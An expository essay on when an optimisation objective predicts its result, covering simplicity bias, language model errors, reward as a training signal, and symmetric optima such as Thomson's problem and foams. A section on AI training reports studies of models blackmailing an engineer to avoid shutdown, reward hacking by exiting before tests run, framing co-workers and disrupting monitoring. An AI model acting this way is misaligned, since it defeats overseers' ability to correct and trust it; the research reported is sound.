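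The derivation requires a large number of outputs, many more inputs than outputs, a non-linear relationship between the two, and simple rules for turning inputs into outputs. Dingle and colleagues show why the rules must be simple by using a grid of 1,024 random entries as the rules. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs then accounted for more than half of the inputs, but these common outputs were not especially simple. The details of the grid determined which outputs were common. When they instead built a grid by repeating one simple row, shifted by one place each time, the bias towards simplicity returned.

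### Symmetric proteins and common RNA shapes

Many proteins join into complexes, which are symmetric much more often than expected from the number of possible arrangements. Johnston and colleagues examined about 34,000 complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of molecular structures. They measured the complexity of each one by the number of different contact surfaces needed to assemble it. Among complexes with six parts, the most common arrangements needed few kinds of surface and were highly symmetric.

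Selection could also produce this pattern if symmetric complexes work better, so Johnston and colleagues built a model in which symmetry gave no fitness advantage. Genes specified square tiles that stuck together into flat shapes, and any shape made of 16 tiles had the highest fitness. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes belong to the two most symmetric classes, but these made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the population, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes.

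A forecaster who knew only the objective could have predicted that the shapes would have 16 tiles, but nothing about their symmetry. To predict the shapes themselves, the forecaster would have had to sample genes at random and count how often each shape appeared. Johnston and colleagues did this with 100 million sets of genes, and the shapes that were common in the sample were also common in the evolved populations.

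The same method gave good predictions for natural RNA. Johnston and colleagues looked up 40,554 natural sequences of 30 letters, which fold into 17,603 of about three million possible shapes. The frequency of each shape in nature had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. For 932 natural sequences of 100 letters, with their shapes grouped into broad types, the correlation was 0.92.

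The protein result is less direct. The proteins with known structures are not a random sample, and symmetric complexes may be easier to study. The tile model shows that mutation alone can produce a strong preference for symmetry, but not how much of the preference in real proteins comes from mutation rather than selection.

### Common functions in neural networks

Many different settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same behaviour. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take seven bits and return one. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or ways of assigning an output to each input. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and found that simple functions came up far more often than complex ones.

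They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit all 64 training examples, and choosing one of these at random would do no better than chance on the other inputs. The trained networks did much better when the function they had to learn was simple.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether simplicity bias was responsible by weakening it, which they did by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. These networks also learned every training example, but they made many more mistakes on the test inputs when the correct function was simple. Both kinds of network did badly when the correct function was very complex.

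Even with the weaker bias of the wider distribution, each of the simplest functions was about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and there were so many complex functions that random weights nearly always produced one. With the original distribution, each function's probability fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose, so random networks produced functions of many different complexities.

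Mingard and colleagues could also predict the main features of what training would find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied how often random networks produced functions at that level by how likely the best-fitting functions at that level were to match all the training examples. A forecast from the objective alone could not have worked, because all 2 × 10¹⁹ functions had a perfect score on the training examples.

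The researchers could not repeat this calculation for two standard image sets because those systems are too large. Networks with wider starting weights again did worse on new images, however, and for one of the sets, wider weights also made random networks produce complex functions more often. When the researchers made the task more complex by giving a quarter or half of the training images wrong labels, the gap between the two kinds of network shrank, as it had in the small networks. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from tendencies that training adds.

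### When simplicity bias gives the wrong forecast

The formula sets only an upper limit on an output's probability. It implies that a complex output must be rare, but a simple output may be rare too. Dingle and colleagues found many outputs far below the limit. Most random inputs lead to outputs near it, but a forecaster who picks a shape from a list of all possible shapes will probably pick one much less common than the formula allows. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) proposes that outputs far below the limit come from simple inputs, and that there are few such inputs.

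Compression can also overestimate complexity, because standard methods miss the simplicity of data such as the digits of π. A system that produced many such outputs could break the estimated limit.

A complex result may be the better forecast even if every simple output is more likely than every complex one. Suppose one simple shape has a probability of 1 per cent and a million complex shapes share the other 99 per cent. The simple shape is the best single guess, but predicting "something complex" will be right 99 per cent of the time.

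Nobody has yet worked out in general which systems show simplicity bias, according to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that many genes affect, since mutations can often push such traits in any direction. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, a simplified computer model of how bodies develop, but adds that clear evidence from real development will be harder to find than evidence from molecules.

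Strong selection can override the bias if it has enough time. Suppose a simple shape appears once every 10 generations, and a complex shape that works much better appears once every 100,000. After 1,000 generations, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the complex shape has appeared. After ten million, it will have appeared about 100 times. Even useful mutations usually die out by chance when they are new, but at least one of those 100 will almost certainly have spread. The simple shape is therefore a good forecast only for the short run.

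### Restraint and cannibalism as mutations

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky considers whether the search might favour restraint or cannibalism, the two outcomes in his main example. He writes that natural selection has "no obvious search order here", because the two "seem around equally simple as mutations". He does not say how he judged their simplicity, which depends on what counts as "restraint" and what counts as "cannibalism".

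How easily mutation can produce a behaviour depends on how much has to change from what the animal already does, not on how easily the behaviour can be described in English. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* applies this idea to simplicity bias by relating the chance of moving from one form to another to how complex the new form is given the old one. Flour beetles already eat some eggs, so eating more of them may require only a stronger appetite. Laying fewer eggs may be at least as easy, because damage to many different genes could cause it.

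Wynne-Edwards proposed something more complicated, since his animals would have to detect crowding while food was still plentiful and breed less in response. The cannibalism Yudkowsky describes is also complicated if the adults eat "especially female larvae", because they would have to tell the sexes apart. Simple versions of both seem to have been within reach in Wade's experiment, where some populations became more cannibalistic and others laid fewer eggs.

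Yudkowsky's forecast does not depend on the two mutations being equally simple. Suppose restraint arises ten times as often as cannibalism but leaves its carriers with 5 per cent fewer offspring than other animals. After 100 generations, the expected number of copies of each new restraint mutation, relative to the rest of the population, falls to 0.6 per cent of its initial value, so arising ten times as often makes little difference to the result. How often each mutation arises matters much more when both traits can spread, as they could in Wade's populations. To measure these rates, a researcher could breed many separate lines from randomly chosen beetles, so that selection has little effect, and record how often egg-laying and cannibalism change.

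## When the product is itself a learner

In Wade's beetles, selection acted directly on the effects of eating eggs or laying fewer of them. Other optimisation processes produce something that itself learns and makes decisions. Natural selection produced the human brain and training produces language models, and both brains and models now act in situations that played no part in their selection.

Suppose a network meets several kinds of situation during training. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the examples, and the network's average score on it is sᵢ, the objective is

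F = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Gaining 10 points on a kind of situation that makes up half of the examples raises the overall score F by 5, while the same gain on a kind that makes up a millionth of them raises F by 0.00001. A kind that never came up has a share of zero, so what the network does there doesn't affect F. With 20 such situations and two possible actions in each, more than a million patterns of behaviour get the same score.

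A forecast from the objective is therefore most reliable for common situations and less reliable for rare ones. For new situations, the forecaster needs other information, such as which of several equally scoring patterns the search tends to find.

The human liking for sweet and fatty food shows that people can seek something other than what natural selection favours. While such food was scarce, someone who sought it would have eaten much the same things as someone who sought whatever would leave them the most descendants, but the two would choose differently in an ice cream shop. A forecaster who knew only what natural selection favours could have predicted that people would want ripe fruit, but not how they would respond to ice cream.

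### Predicting a language model's mistakes

A language model first learns to predict each word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the Internet, using the words before it. This is called autoregression. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used this objective to forecast the mistakes that models would make on other tasks. The approach comes from cognitive science, where researchers often explain a mind's abilities by the problems it had to solve as it developed. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored food.

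McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity, and worse when the correct answer was improbable text. They also expected improbable inputs to lower performance, but by less. They made these predictions even for tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should not matter.

Their argument about improbable answers uses Bayes' rule, by which the most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

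P(input | output) × P(output).

In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Only one sentence fits a given message, so the first factor should settle the answer. But a network only estimates that factor, so the second also matters whenever the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the correct word in a message is "code", but "come" would be 100 times as probable in that sentence. If the network's estimate of the first factor favours "code" by 20 to 1, "come" is still favoured overall by 5 to 1. At 10,000 to 1, "code" is favoured overall by 100 to 1. Mistakes should therefore become rarer as a model gets better at a task, and those that remain should still tend towards familiar text.

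McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results. In the first four rows the task is common or rare, and in the last three the correct answer is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words.

| Task | Probable version | Accuracy | Improbable version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join one letter from each word | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
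| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 x + 32 | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Jumble | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Jumble | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Jumble | 2% |

A shift of 13 is common because people use it to hide spoilers in online forums. The first formula in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Someone judging difficulty by human standards would have expected almost no difference among the first four rows, since a person who can decode one shift can decode any other.

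Sorting helps check whether reverse order is simply harder. In a large sample of Internet text, alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. Ascending and descending numerical order appeared about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 per cent of the time in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order.

The objective also predicted which wrong answers the models would give. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of several ordinary sentences to a similar but unlikely one, then encoded the sentences. Both models produced the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4, for example, changed "otters" to "others" in a sentence about collaborating with otters. With a shift of 10, which is rare, it sometimes produced a famous line unrelated to the message, such as the start of Hamlet's best-known speech. The formula implies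 this result when a model has hardly learned the cipher, because the answer then depends almost entirely on P(output).

The forecast was less accurate about the order of the common ciphers. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 (82 and 76 per cent) than with a shift of 13, though 13 was by far the most frequent in the text sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from this sample. They also predicted how GPT-4 would do on one version of a task relative to another, but not its accuracy on either. Because they picked tasks on which they expected mistakes, the results do not show how often GPT-4 made mistakes in ordinary use.

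### Models trained to reason

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, compared with GPT-4's 3 per cent. On the original tests, it did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones.

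The difference returned when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did worse with 12 when the answer was less probable. Its accuracy on one cipher test ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning on improbable answers, and on some rare tasks it used far more than on common ones, even when it was just as accurate.

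McCoy and colleagues see both the gains and the remaining gaps as support for their approach, because OpenAI had optimised o1 for reasoning and probably also for predicting text. This test was easier to pass than their first one, because if the gaps had disappeared, they could have credited the reasoning training. To predict how a model trained in several ways will behave, someone would have to estimate how much each kind of training contributes.

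Later work supports a weaker version of the original forecast. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested models on logic puzzles about what people know about each other's knowledge. Changes in wording affected the models much less than earlier research had suggested, but the models still struggled when a familiar solution pattern no longer applied. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to models without giving examples, and chose rules that went against the usual patterns of text. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules.

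Understanding an instruction helps a network predict the text that follows it, so the objective gives no reason to rule that ability out. A forecaster who assumed that text prediction could only produce familiar sequences of words would have missed it. Zimmerman and colleagues still found that the models' tendency to produce familiar text strongly limited what they wrote.

The objective also leaves room for differences between models. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, but each model favoured some shifts, and these preferences differed between models. Someone who knew that the models had learned from Internet text would expect some bias, but would not expect it to differ from model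 to model.

### Reward as a cause and as a goal

After learning to predict text, many language models go through *reinforcement learning*. A program gives each of the model's attempts at a task a score, called *reward*, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This does not necessarily mean that the model will want reward, or that it will pursue reward by any means once it is capable enough.

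Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. Suppose an agent received reward in training whenever it ate pizza. A reward optimiser would skip the pizza if it could get the reward anyway, while an agent that had come to like pizza would eat it even without reward. Both agents would have scored the same in training, because pizza and reward always came together.

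Turner argues that training will not generally produce agents that care mainly about reward. His argument covers a family of methods in which, at its simplest, each update to the weights is

step size × R × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the reward, which sets how far the weights move. The network does not need to observe the reward or have any concept of it. If the agent never tried to seize control of the machine that issues rewards, no update directly strengthened that action. In Turner's view, reward shapes the agent's thinking but need not be what the agent thinks about.

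*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asks for proofs or experiments, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern for the opposite view, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that predicts the reward from each option and picks the option with the highest predicted reward. Turner's argument does not cover such an agent, which would choose the reward over the pizza.

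Language models are harder to classify. Developers often train them with the kinds of methods Turner discusses, but a capable model can also work out how a program will score its answer and plan accordingly. The reward hacking described earlier shows that some models cheat to pass tests, but not whether they do so for the reward or because they have come to treat passing tests as the task. To find out, a researcher would have to offer a model a reward for failing the tests.

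Some of the disagreement is about words. The training algorithm pushes the weights towards higher reward, but that does not establish whether the trained network chooses actions in order to get reward.

Human goals come from two such stages. Natural selection favoured genes that build brains with certain sources of pleasure and pain, and each person then learns particular goals from experience. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong essay, notes that humans are born with very few specific targets, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. No one is born wanting to win at chess, so to predict a chess player's ambitions from selection for reproductive success, a forecaster would need to know what circuitry selection built and what a person with that circuitry learns in a world containing chess.

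Training can score each of a network's answers separately, while natural selection depends on how many descendants an animal leaves over its whole life. Reward should therefore predict a network's behaviour in scored situations better than reproductive success predicts a person's. Knowing the reward still doesn't help a forecaster choose between two motives that earned the same reward.

### Strange motives and safe behaviour

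In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that, because of this gap, training gives AI systems strange motives that nobody can predict from the objective. Training selects for behaviour, and many different motives would lead to the same behaviour in training. The motive a system acquires depends on details that its developers neither choose nor understand, so it will probably not be the one they intended. Yudkowsky and Soares think a powerful enough system would pursue its motive to an extreme, much as Dantzig's computer prescribed an extreme amount of vinegar.

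The formula for F shows why the motives tie, but how likely each one is cannot be inferred from the number that tie. In the small networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, training favoured simple functions over far more numerous complex ones. A similar bias could make the intended motive likely if it is simple for a network to represent, and unlikely if some crude substitute is simpler. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also depends on how far the system pursues its motive, since a strange preference does little harm if the system does not push it to extremes.

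The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concentrates on this last point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He accepts that alien motives would be a problem in a system that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could, and he thinks that even human-like motives with small flaws would be a problem there. But he argues that developers do not have to build such a system. They need systems that follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter, and a system with alien motives could do that. He is thinking mainly of AI systems of intermediate ability, which people could use to help make later ones safe.

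This reduces what a forecaster has to predict. Fig wasps that lay their sons first do not seem to calculate the best sex ratio, yet they come close to it in figs with one to three mothers. Someone who cared only about those figs could expect a nearly optimal ratio without knowing what rule the wasps followed. The rule fails in crowded figs. The equivalent danger for AI is a situation that developers cannot safely use for training because mistakes in it are catastrophic.

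Carlsmith discusses that step in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. He thinks that if developers can make a system follow instructions on safe inputs, and can prevent it from faking good behaviour during tests, then getting it to follow instructions on dangerous inputs becomes much easier. He considers it an open question whether people can oversee capable systems well enough to make them follow instructions on safe inputs, and says that the available ways of preventing faking could easily fail. Dangerous inputs may also differ from safe ones in ways that change the system's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange motives to emerge at this step, while Carlsmith regards the step as a scientific problem that researchers might solve.

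### Are people's expectations a better guide to language models?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, whereas natural selection used no such text. People's expectations might therefore predict the behaviour of language models better than they predicted that of wolves and beetles.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models and 100 people on 30 riddles, each in its original form and in a version altered so that the obvious answer was correct. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday.

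The models answered 84.9 per cent of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. People answered 50.5 per cent of the real riddles correctly and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick.

Someone could have predicted that the models would find the altered riddles harder by asking what kind of text usually follows a riddle, because on the Internet it is nearly always a clever answer. Using their own experience would have led them to the opposite prediction. The researchers also gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asked it to continue. The better the models could recite a riddle, the more often they solved the original and the less often they solved the altered version, which supports this explanation.

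The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None used its extended reasoning mode, which might have helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than the others at recognising when there was no trick. Newer models have replaced all three, so the direction of the mistakes is more informative than their rate.

*BrainBench* (2026) reports a similar weakness. For example, people usually walk to places nearby, but someone going to a car wash has to bring the car. The models averaged 40 per cent on puzzles like this one, which have an unstated physical requirement. They could state that a car wash needs a car, but often failed to use that fact.

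Comparisons of how people and models approach problems have had mixed results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that the two put similar effort into finding explanations. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that people and models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose different goals when directing their own learning.

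People know a lot about what other people write, which often helps them predict what a language model will write. Asking what they would do in the model's place is riskier. The two methods give different predictions for the altered riddles, and only the first method predicts correctly.

### What carries over from training

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates why Anthropic's own models did this and what training would stop it. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations, while in the scenario the model worked as an agent that could use software tools.

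Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model had reverted to what it learned from predicting text and treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story, of the kind in which AI systems often behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, further training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Someone who knew how AI systems behave in science fiction and how little of the safety training involved agents might have predicted the problem, but Kutasov and colleagues worked out this explanation only afterwards.

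They then compared several sets of training examples. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each set, averaged over scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
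| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

In the second row, misbehaviour fell by only a third, even though every example showed the AI resisting almost the same temptation. Someone who thought of the objective as good behaviour in these scenarios would have expected a large improvement. Examples of advice to users worked far better, although the user faced the dilemma in those, not the AI.

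The last two rows show that changing the situation was not enough. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, and without this step the advice helped even less than the first set of scenarios. The content of the answers mattered a great deal in both kinds of training. This is easier to predict given that the literal objective was to reproduce the text of each answer, including any reasons in it. But we cannot calculate from the objective how much the reasons offered to a user will affect what the model does as an agent.

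The advice had a clearer advantage outside the scenarios. The model trained on it did best in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in assessments the researchers had kept separate. Anthropic used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

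A model's earlier training can also affect what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents came first, so a forecaster who studied only the examples could not have predicted the difference.

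In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute then tried to reproduce this with models and training software that anyone can download. They gave the models programming problems with three known ways to cheat, such as making the program exit with a success code before the tests could run.

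In one set of experiments, the instructions described these tricks and told the models not to use them, but cheating still earned the reward. All four models learned to cheat under most of the training settings. A forecaster could have predicted this from the objective, but not from the instructions. In another set, the models knew about the tricks only from documents in earlier training. Two learned to cheat and the other two never did, although the reward for cheating was the same for all four.

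The wider effects were much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues gave the models a chance to frame a co-worker, and two copies of a small model called Olmo 7B, trained identically except for the random seed, did so 65 and 39 per cent of the time. The same copies tried to disrupt monitoring in only 4 and 10 per cent of cases. Some of this misbehaviour may not have come from learning to cheat, because the same model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run where the tricks did not work. In two of the other models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in theirs.

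The score depended on passing tests and using the right format, and framing a colleague affected neither. Golechha and colleagues did not find a similar effect in every model that cheats. When they combined the documents with the instructions, their largest model learned to cheat, but its overall rate of misalignment went down. This counts against plausible explanations such as that characters who cheat in human writing often do other bad things, which would predict the effect in all of these models.

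Developers who test a model before releasing it face the same difficulty, because they can only try some of the situations it will meet. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a deliberate fault that makes it impossible to complete within the limits set for the model.

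## When elegance predicts the answer, and when it does not

In an open field, a fence of fixed length encloses the most area when it forms a circle, which is also the most symmetric shape. A forecaster might generalise from this and always predict the simplest or most symmetric candidate. We can test that rule on problems with known answers.

### Charges on a sphere

In 1904 the physicist J. J. Thomson asked how equal electric charges that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere. In suitable units, each pair of charges a distance d apart adds 1/d to the energy, and the objective is to minimise the total.

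Two charges on a sphere settle at opposite ends of a diameter, and three form an equilateral triangle around the equator. Four form a tetrahedron, six an octahedron and 12 an icosahedron. These are three of the five Platonic solids, which have identical regular faces and the same number of faces at every corner. The other two are the cube, with eight corners, and the dodecahedron, with 20. Someone who had noticed the pattern would predict a cube for eight charges.

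The best arrangement for eight charges is a *square antiprism*, which is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees and its top and bottom faces moved slightly closer together, keeping all the charges on the sphere. The table shows the sum over the 28 pairs for a sphere of radius 1.

| Pairs | Number | Distance | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube: along an edge | 12 | 1.15 | 10.3923 |
| Cube: across a face | 12 | 1.63 | 7.3485 |
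| Cube: through the centre | 4 | 2.00 | 2.0000 |
| **Cube, total** | 28 | | **19.7408** |
| Antiprism: neighbours in one square | 8 | 1.17 | 6.8303 |
| Antiprism: opposite corners of one square | 4 | 1.66 | 2.4149 |
| Antiprism: nearer pairs in different squares | 8 | 1.29 | 6.2127 |
| Antiprism: farther pairs in different squares | 8 | 1.90 | 4.2174 |
| **Antiprism, total** | 28 | | **19.6753** |

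The 45-degree turn alone lowers the energy from 19.741 to 19.682, and moving the squares closer together lowers it further to 19.675. Even a 10-degree turn lowers the cube's energy to 19.734, so the cube is not a local optimum. Its symmetry balances the forces on each charge, but this equilibrium is unstable.

*Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere* (Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no arrangement of eight charges has lower energy than the antiprism. The dodecahedron is not optimal either, with an energy of 151.80 compared with 150.88 for the best known arrangement of 20 charges. For most numbers of charges, such as five, seven or 11, the Platonic rule makes no prediction because no Platonic solid has that many corners. In the best known arrangement of 11 charges, the average position of the charges is slightly away from the centre of the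 sphere.

The best arrangement can also depend on how the repulsion weakens with distance. Suppose each pair contributes 1/dˢ instead of 1/d. The tetrahedron, octahedron and icosahedron remain best for every positive s. Five charges form two triangular pyramids joined at their bases until s reaches about 15.05, and just above that value a square-based pyramid is better. A forecaster who judged the two shapes by elegance would make the same prediction on both sides of that value.

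For eight points, Kryvonos and colleagues proved that some square antiprism is the best arrangement under each of the power laws above. They also disproved Cohn and Woo's conjecture that this holds for every force in a very broad family of repulsive forces, by finding one in the family for which another arrangement beats every square antiprism.

### When symmetry is guaranteed

Some problems must have a symmetric solution. A minimisation objective is *strictly convex* if the candidate halfway between any two different candidates is always in the option space and scores less than the average of their scores.

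If a strictly convex objective gives every candidate the same score as its mirror image, a candidate that minimises it must be its own mirror image. The mirror image of an optimum has the same score, so it is also an optimum. If the two were different, the candidate halfway between them would score lower than both, which is impossible because an optimum has the lowest possible score. The same argument shows that there cannot be two optima, and it works for rotations or swaps as well as reflections. When the aim is to maximise a score, the candidate halfway between any two different candidates must instead score more than the average of their scores.

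Suppose the person who divides 10 hours between two activities now earns √x points for x hours on either one. Five hours on each earn about 4.5 points in total, while ten hours on one earn about 3.2, so the equal division is best. If x hours earn x² points instead, the equal division earns 50 points, the lowest possible total, and ten hours on one activity earn 100, the highest. Both scoring rules treat the two activities alike, but the second has two mirror-image optima at the corners of the option space, each with all ten hours on one activity.

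The guarantee cannot apply to Thomson's problem. If the problem were strictly convex, it would have only one optimum. Swapping two charges leaves the energy unchanged, so it would have to leave that optimum unchanged too. Both charges would then be at the same point, where their energy is infinite. Something else must explain why the icosahedron is optimal.

Convexity can still help within a small region. For very steep forces (s ≥ 124), Kryvonos and colleagues showed that every balanced arrangement with low enough energy lies close to one particular antiprism. The energy is strictly convex in that neighbourhood, so only one arrangement there can be balanced. They already knew from symmetry that an antiprism there is balanced, so it must be the only one.

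Without convexity, a result may still be symmetric because the search tends to find simple candidates, as with the protein complexes and RNA shapes.

### Honeycombs, foams and packed squares

The honeycomb is a case where the elegant answer is correct. People guessed in antiquity that regular hexagons divide a plane into equal areas with the least total length of wall, and the mathematician Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. A regular hexagon with an area of 1 has a perimeter of 3.72, compared with 4 for a square and 4.56 for an equilateral triangle.

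In 1887 Lord Kelvin asked the same question in three dimensions: which cells of equal volume fill space with the least wall area? He proposed identical, slightly curved 14-sided cells, each with six four-sided faces and eight six-sided ones. In 1993 the physicists Denis Weaire and Robert Phelan used a computer to find a foam with less wall area. It mixes two kinds of cell, one with 12 faces and one with 14. For a volume of 1, its cells have an average surface area of about 5.288, compared with 5.306 for Kelvin's.

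The angles at which a foam's walls and edges meet may explain why the most symmetric structure is best in the plane but not in space. In a flat foam, three walls meet at 120 degrees, the angle of a regular hexagon. In a three-dimensional foam, edges meet at about 109.5 degrees. A regular polygon with that angle would need 5.10 sides, so no regular polygon fits exactly. Kelvin's faces have 5.14 sides on average, and Weaire and Phelan's have 5.11. A forecaster in 1887 could have used the mismatch in three dimensions to doubt, though not to disprove, that the most uniform foam would be the best.

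In square packing, a small change in the option space can make a neat answer fail. The problem is to find the smallest square container that holds n unit squares. If the unit squares must stay parallel to the container, a plain grid is always optimal, according to *Axis-parallel square packing with an exact formula for optimal packing* (2026). The proof rounds down the coordinates of each unit square's lower left corner. Two squares whose corners round to the same point would overlap, and a container with a side shorter than 5 has only 16 such points. So 17 squares need a side of 5, even though that container could hold 25.

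If the squares can be rotated, five of them fit in a container with a side of 2 + 1/√2, or about 2.71, instead of 3. The arrangement is still symmetric, with four squares in the corners and one in the middle, tilted at 45 degrees. The container's diagonal spans the diagonals of two corner squares, each √2 long, and one side of the middle square, which is 1 long. This gives the formula.

In 1998 John Bidwell found the best known packing of 17 unit squares in a larger square, whose side is about 4.676. The packing has no symmetry, and several squares are tilted at odd angles with irregular gaps between them. This irregularity comes from the container's walls rather than from the number 17. *Packing Squares in a Torus* (2011) considers a container without walls, where anything that crosses one side re-enters from the opposite side, and 17 squares fit there with no gaps.

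### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which form eight such pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

Erdős expected a square grid with carefully chosen spacing to be close to the best. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, a point well inside the grid has four partners. If they are a fifth of a unit apart, it has 12, because five steps in one direction cover one unit, and so do three steps one way and four the other. By choosing spacings with more and more such combinations, Erdős obtained about

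n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, for some positive constant c. The term added to 1 in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above a fixed number larger than 1.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. It replaced the grid with lattices in more and more dimensions, built from systems of algebraic numbers, and flattened part of each lattice onto a plane. It chose the lattices so that a great many of the steps between points are exactly one unit long after flattening. As the dimension grows, the number of points and the unit distances per point both grow exponentially. If each added dimension doubled the unit distances per point and multiplied the number of points by 2⁷⁰, each of n points would be one unit away from about n^(1/70), or n^0.014, others, however large n became.

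Those figures are invented, but the exponent they give is close to the 1.014 that Sawin (2026) later proved in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) reports a later improvement to about 1.0316. An upper bound from 1984 rules out anything above 4/3. The flattened lattices therefore do better than the grid, but nobody has shown that they are the best possible.

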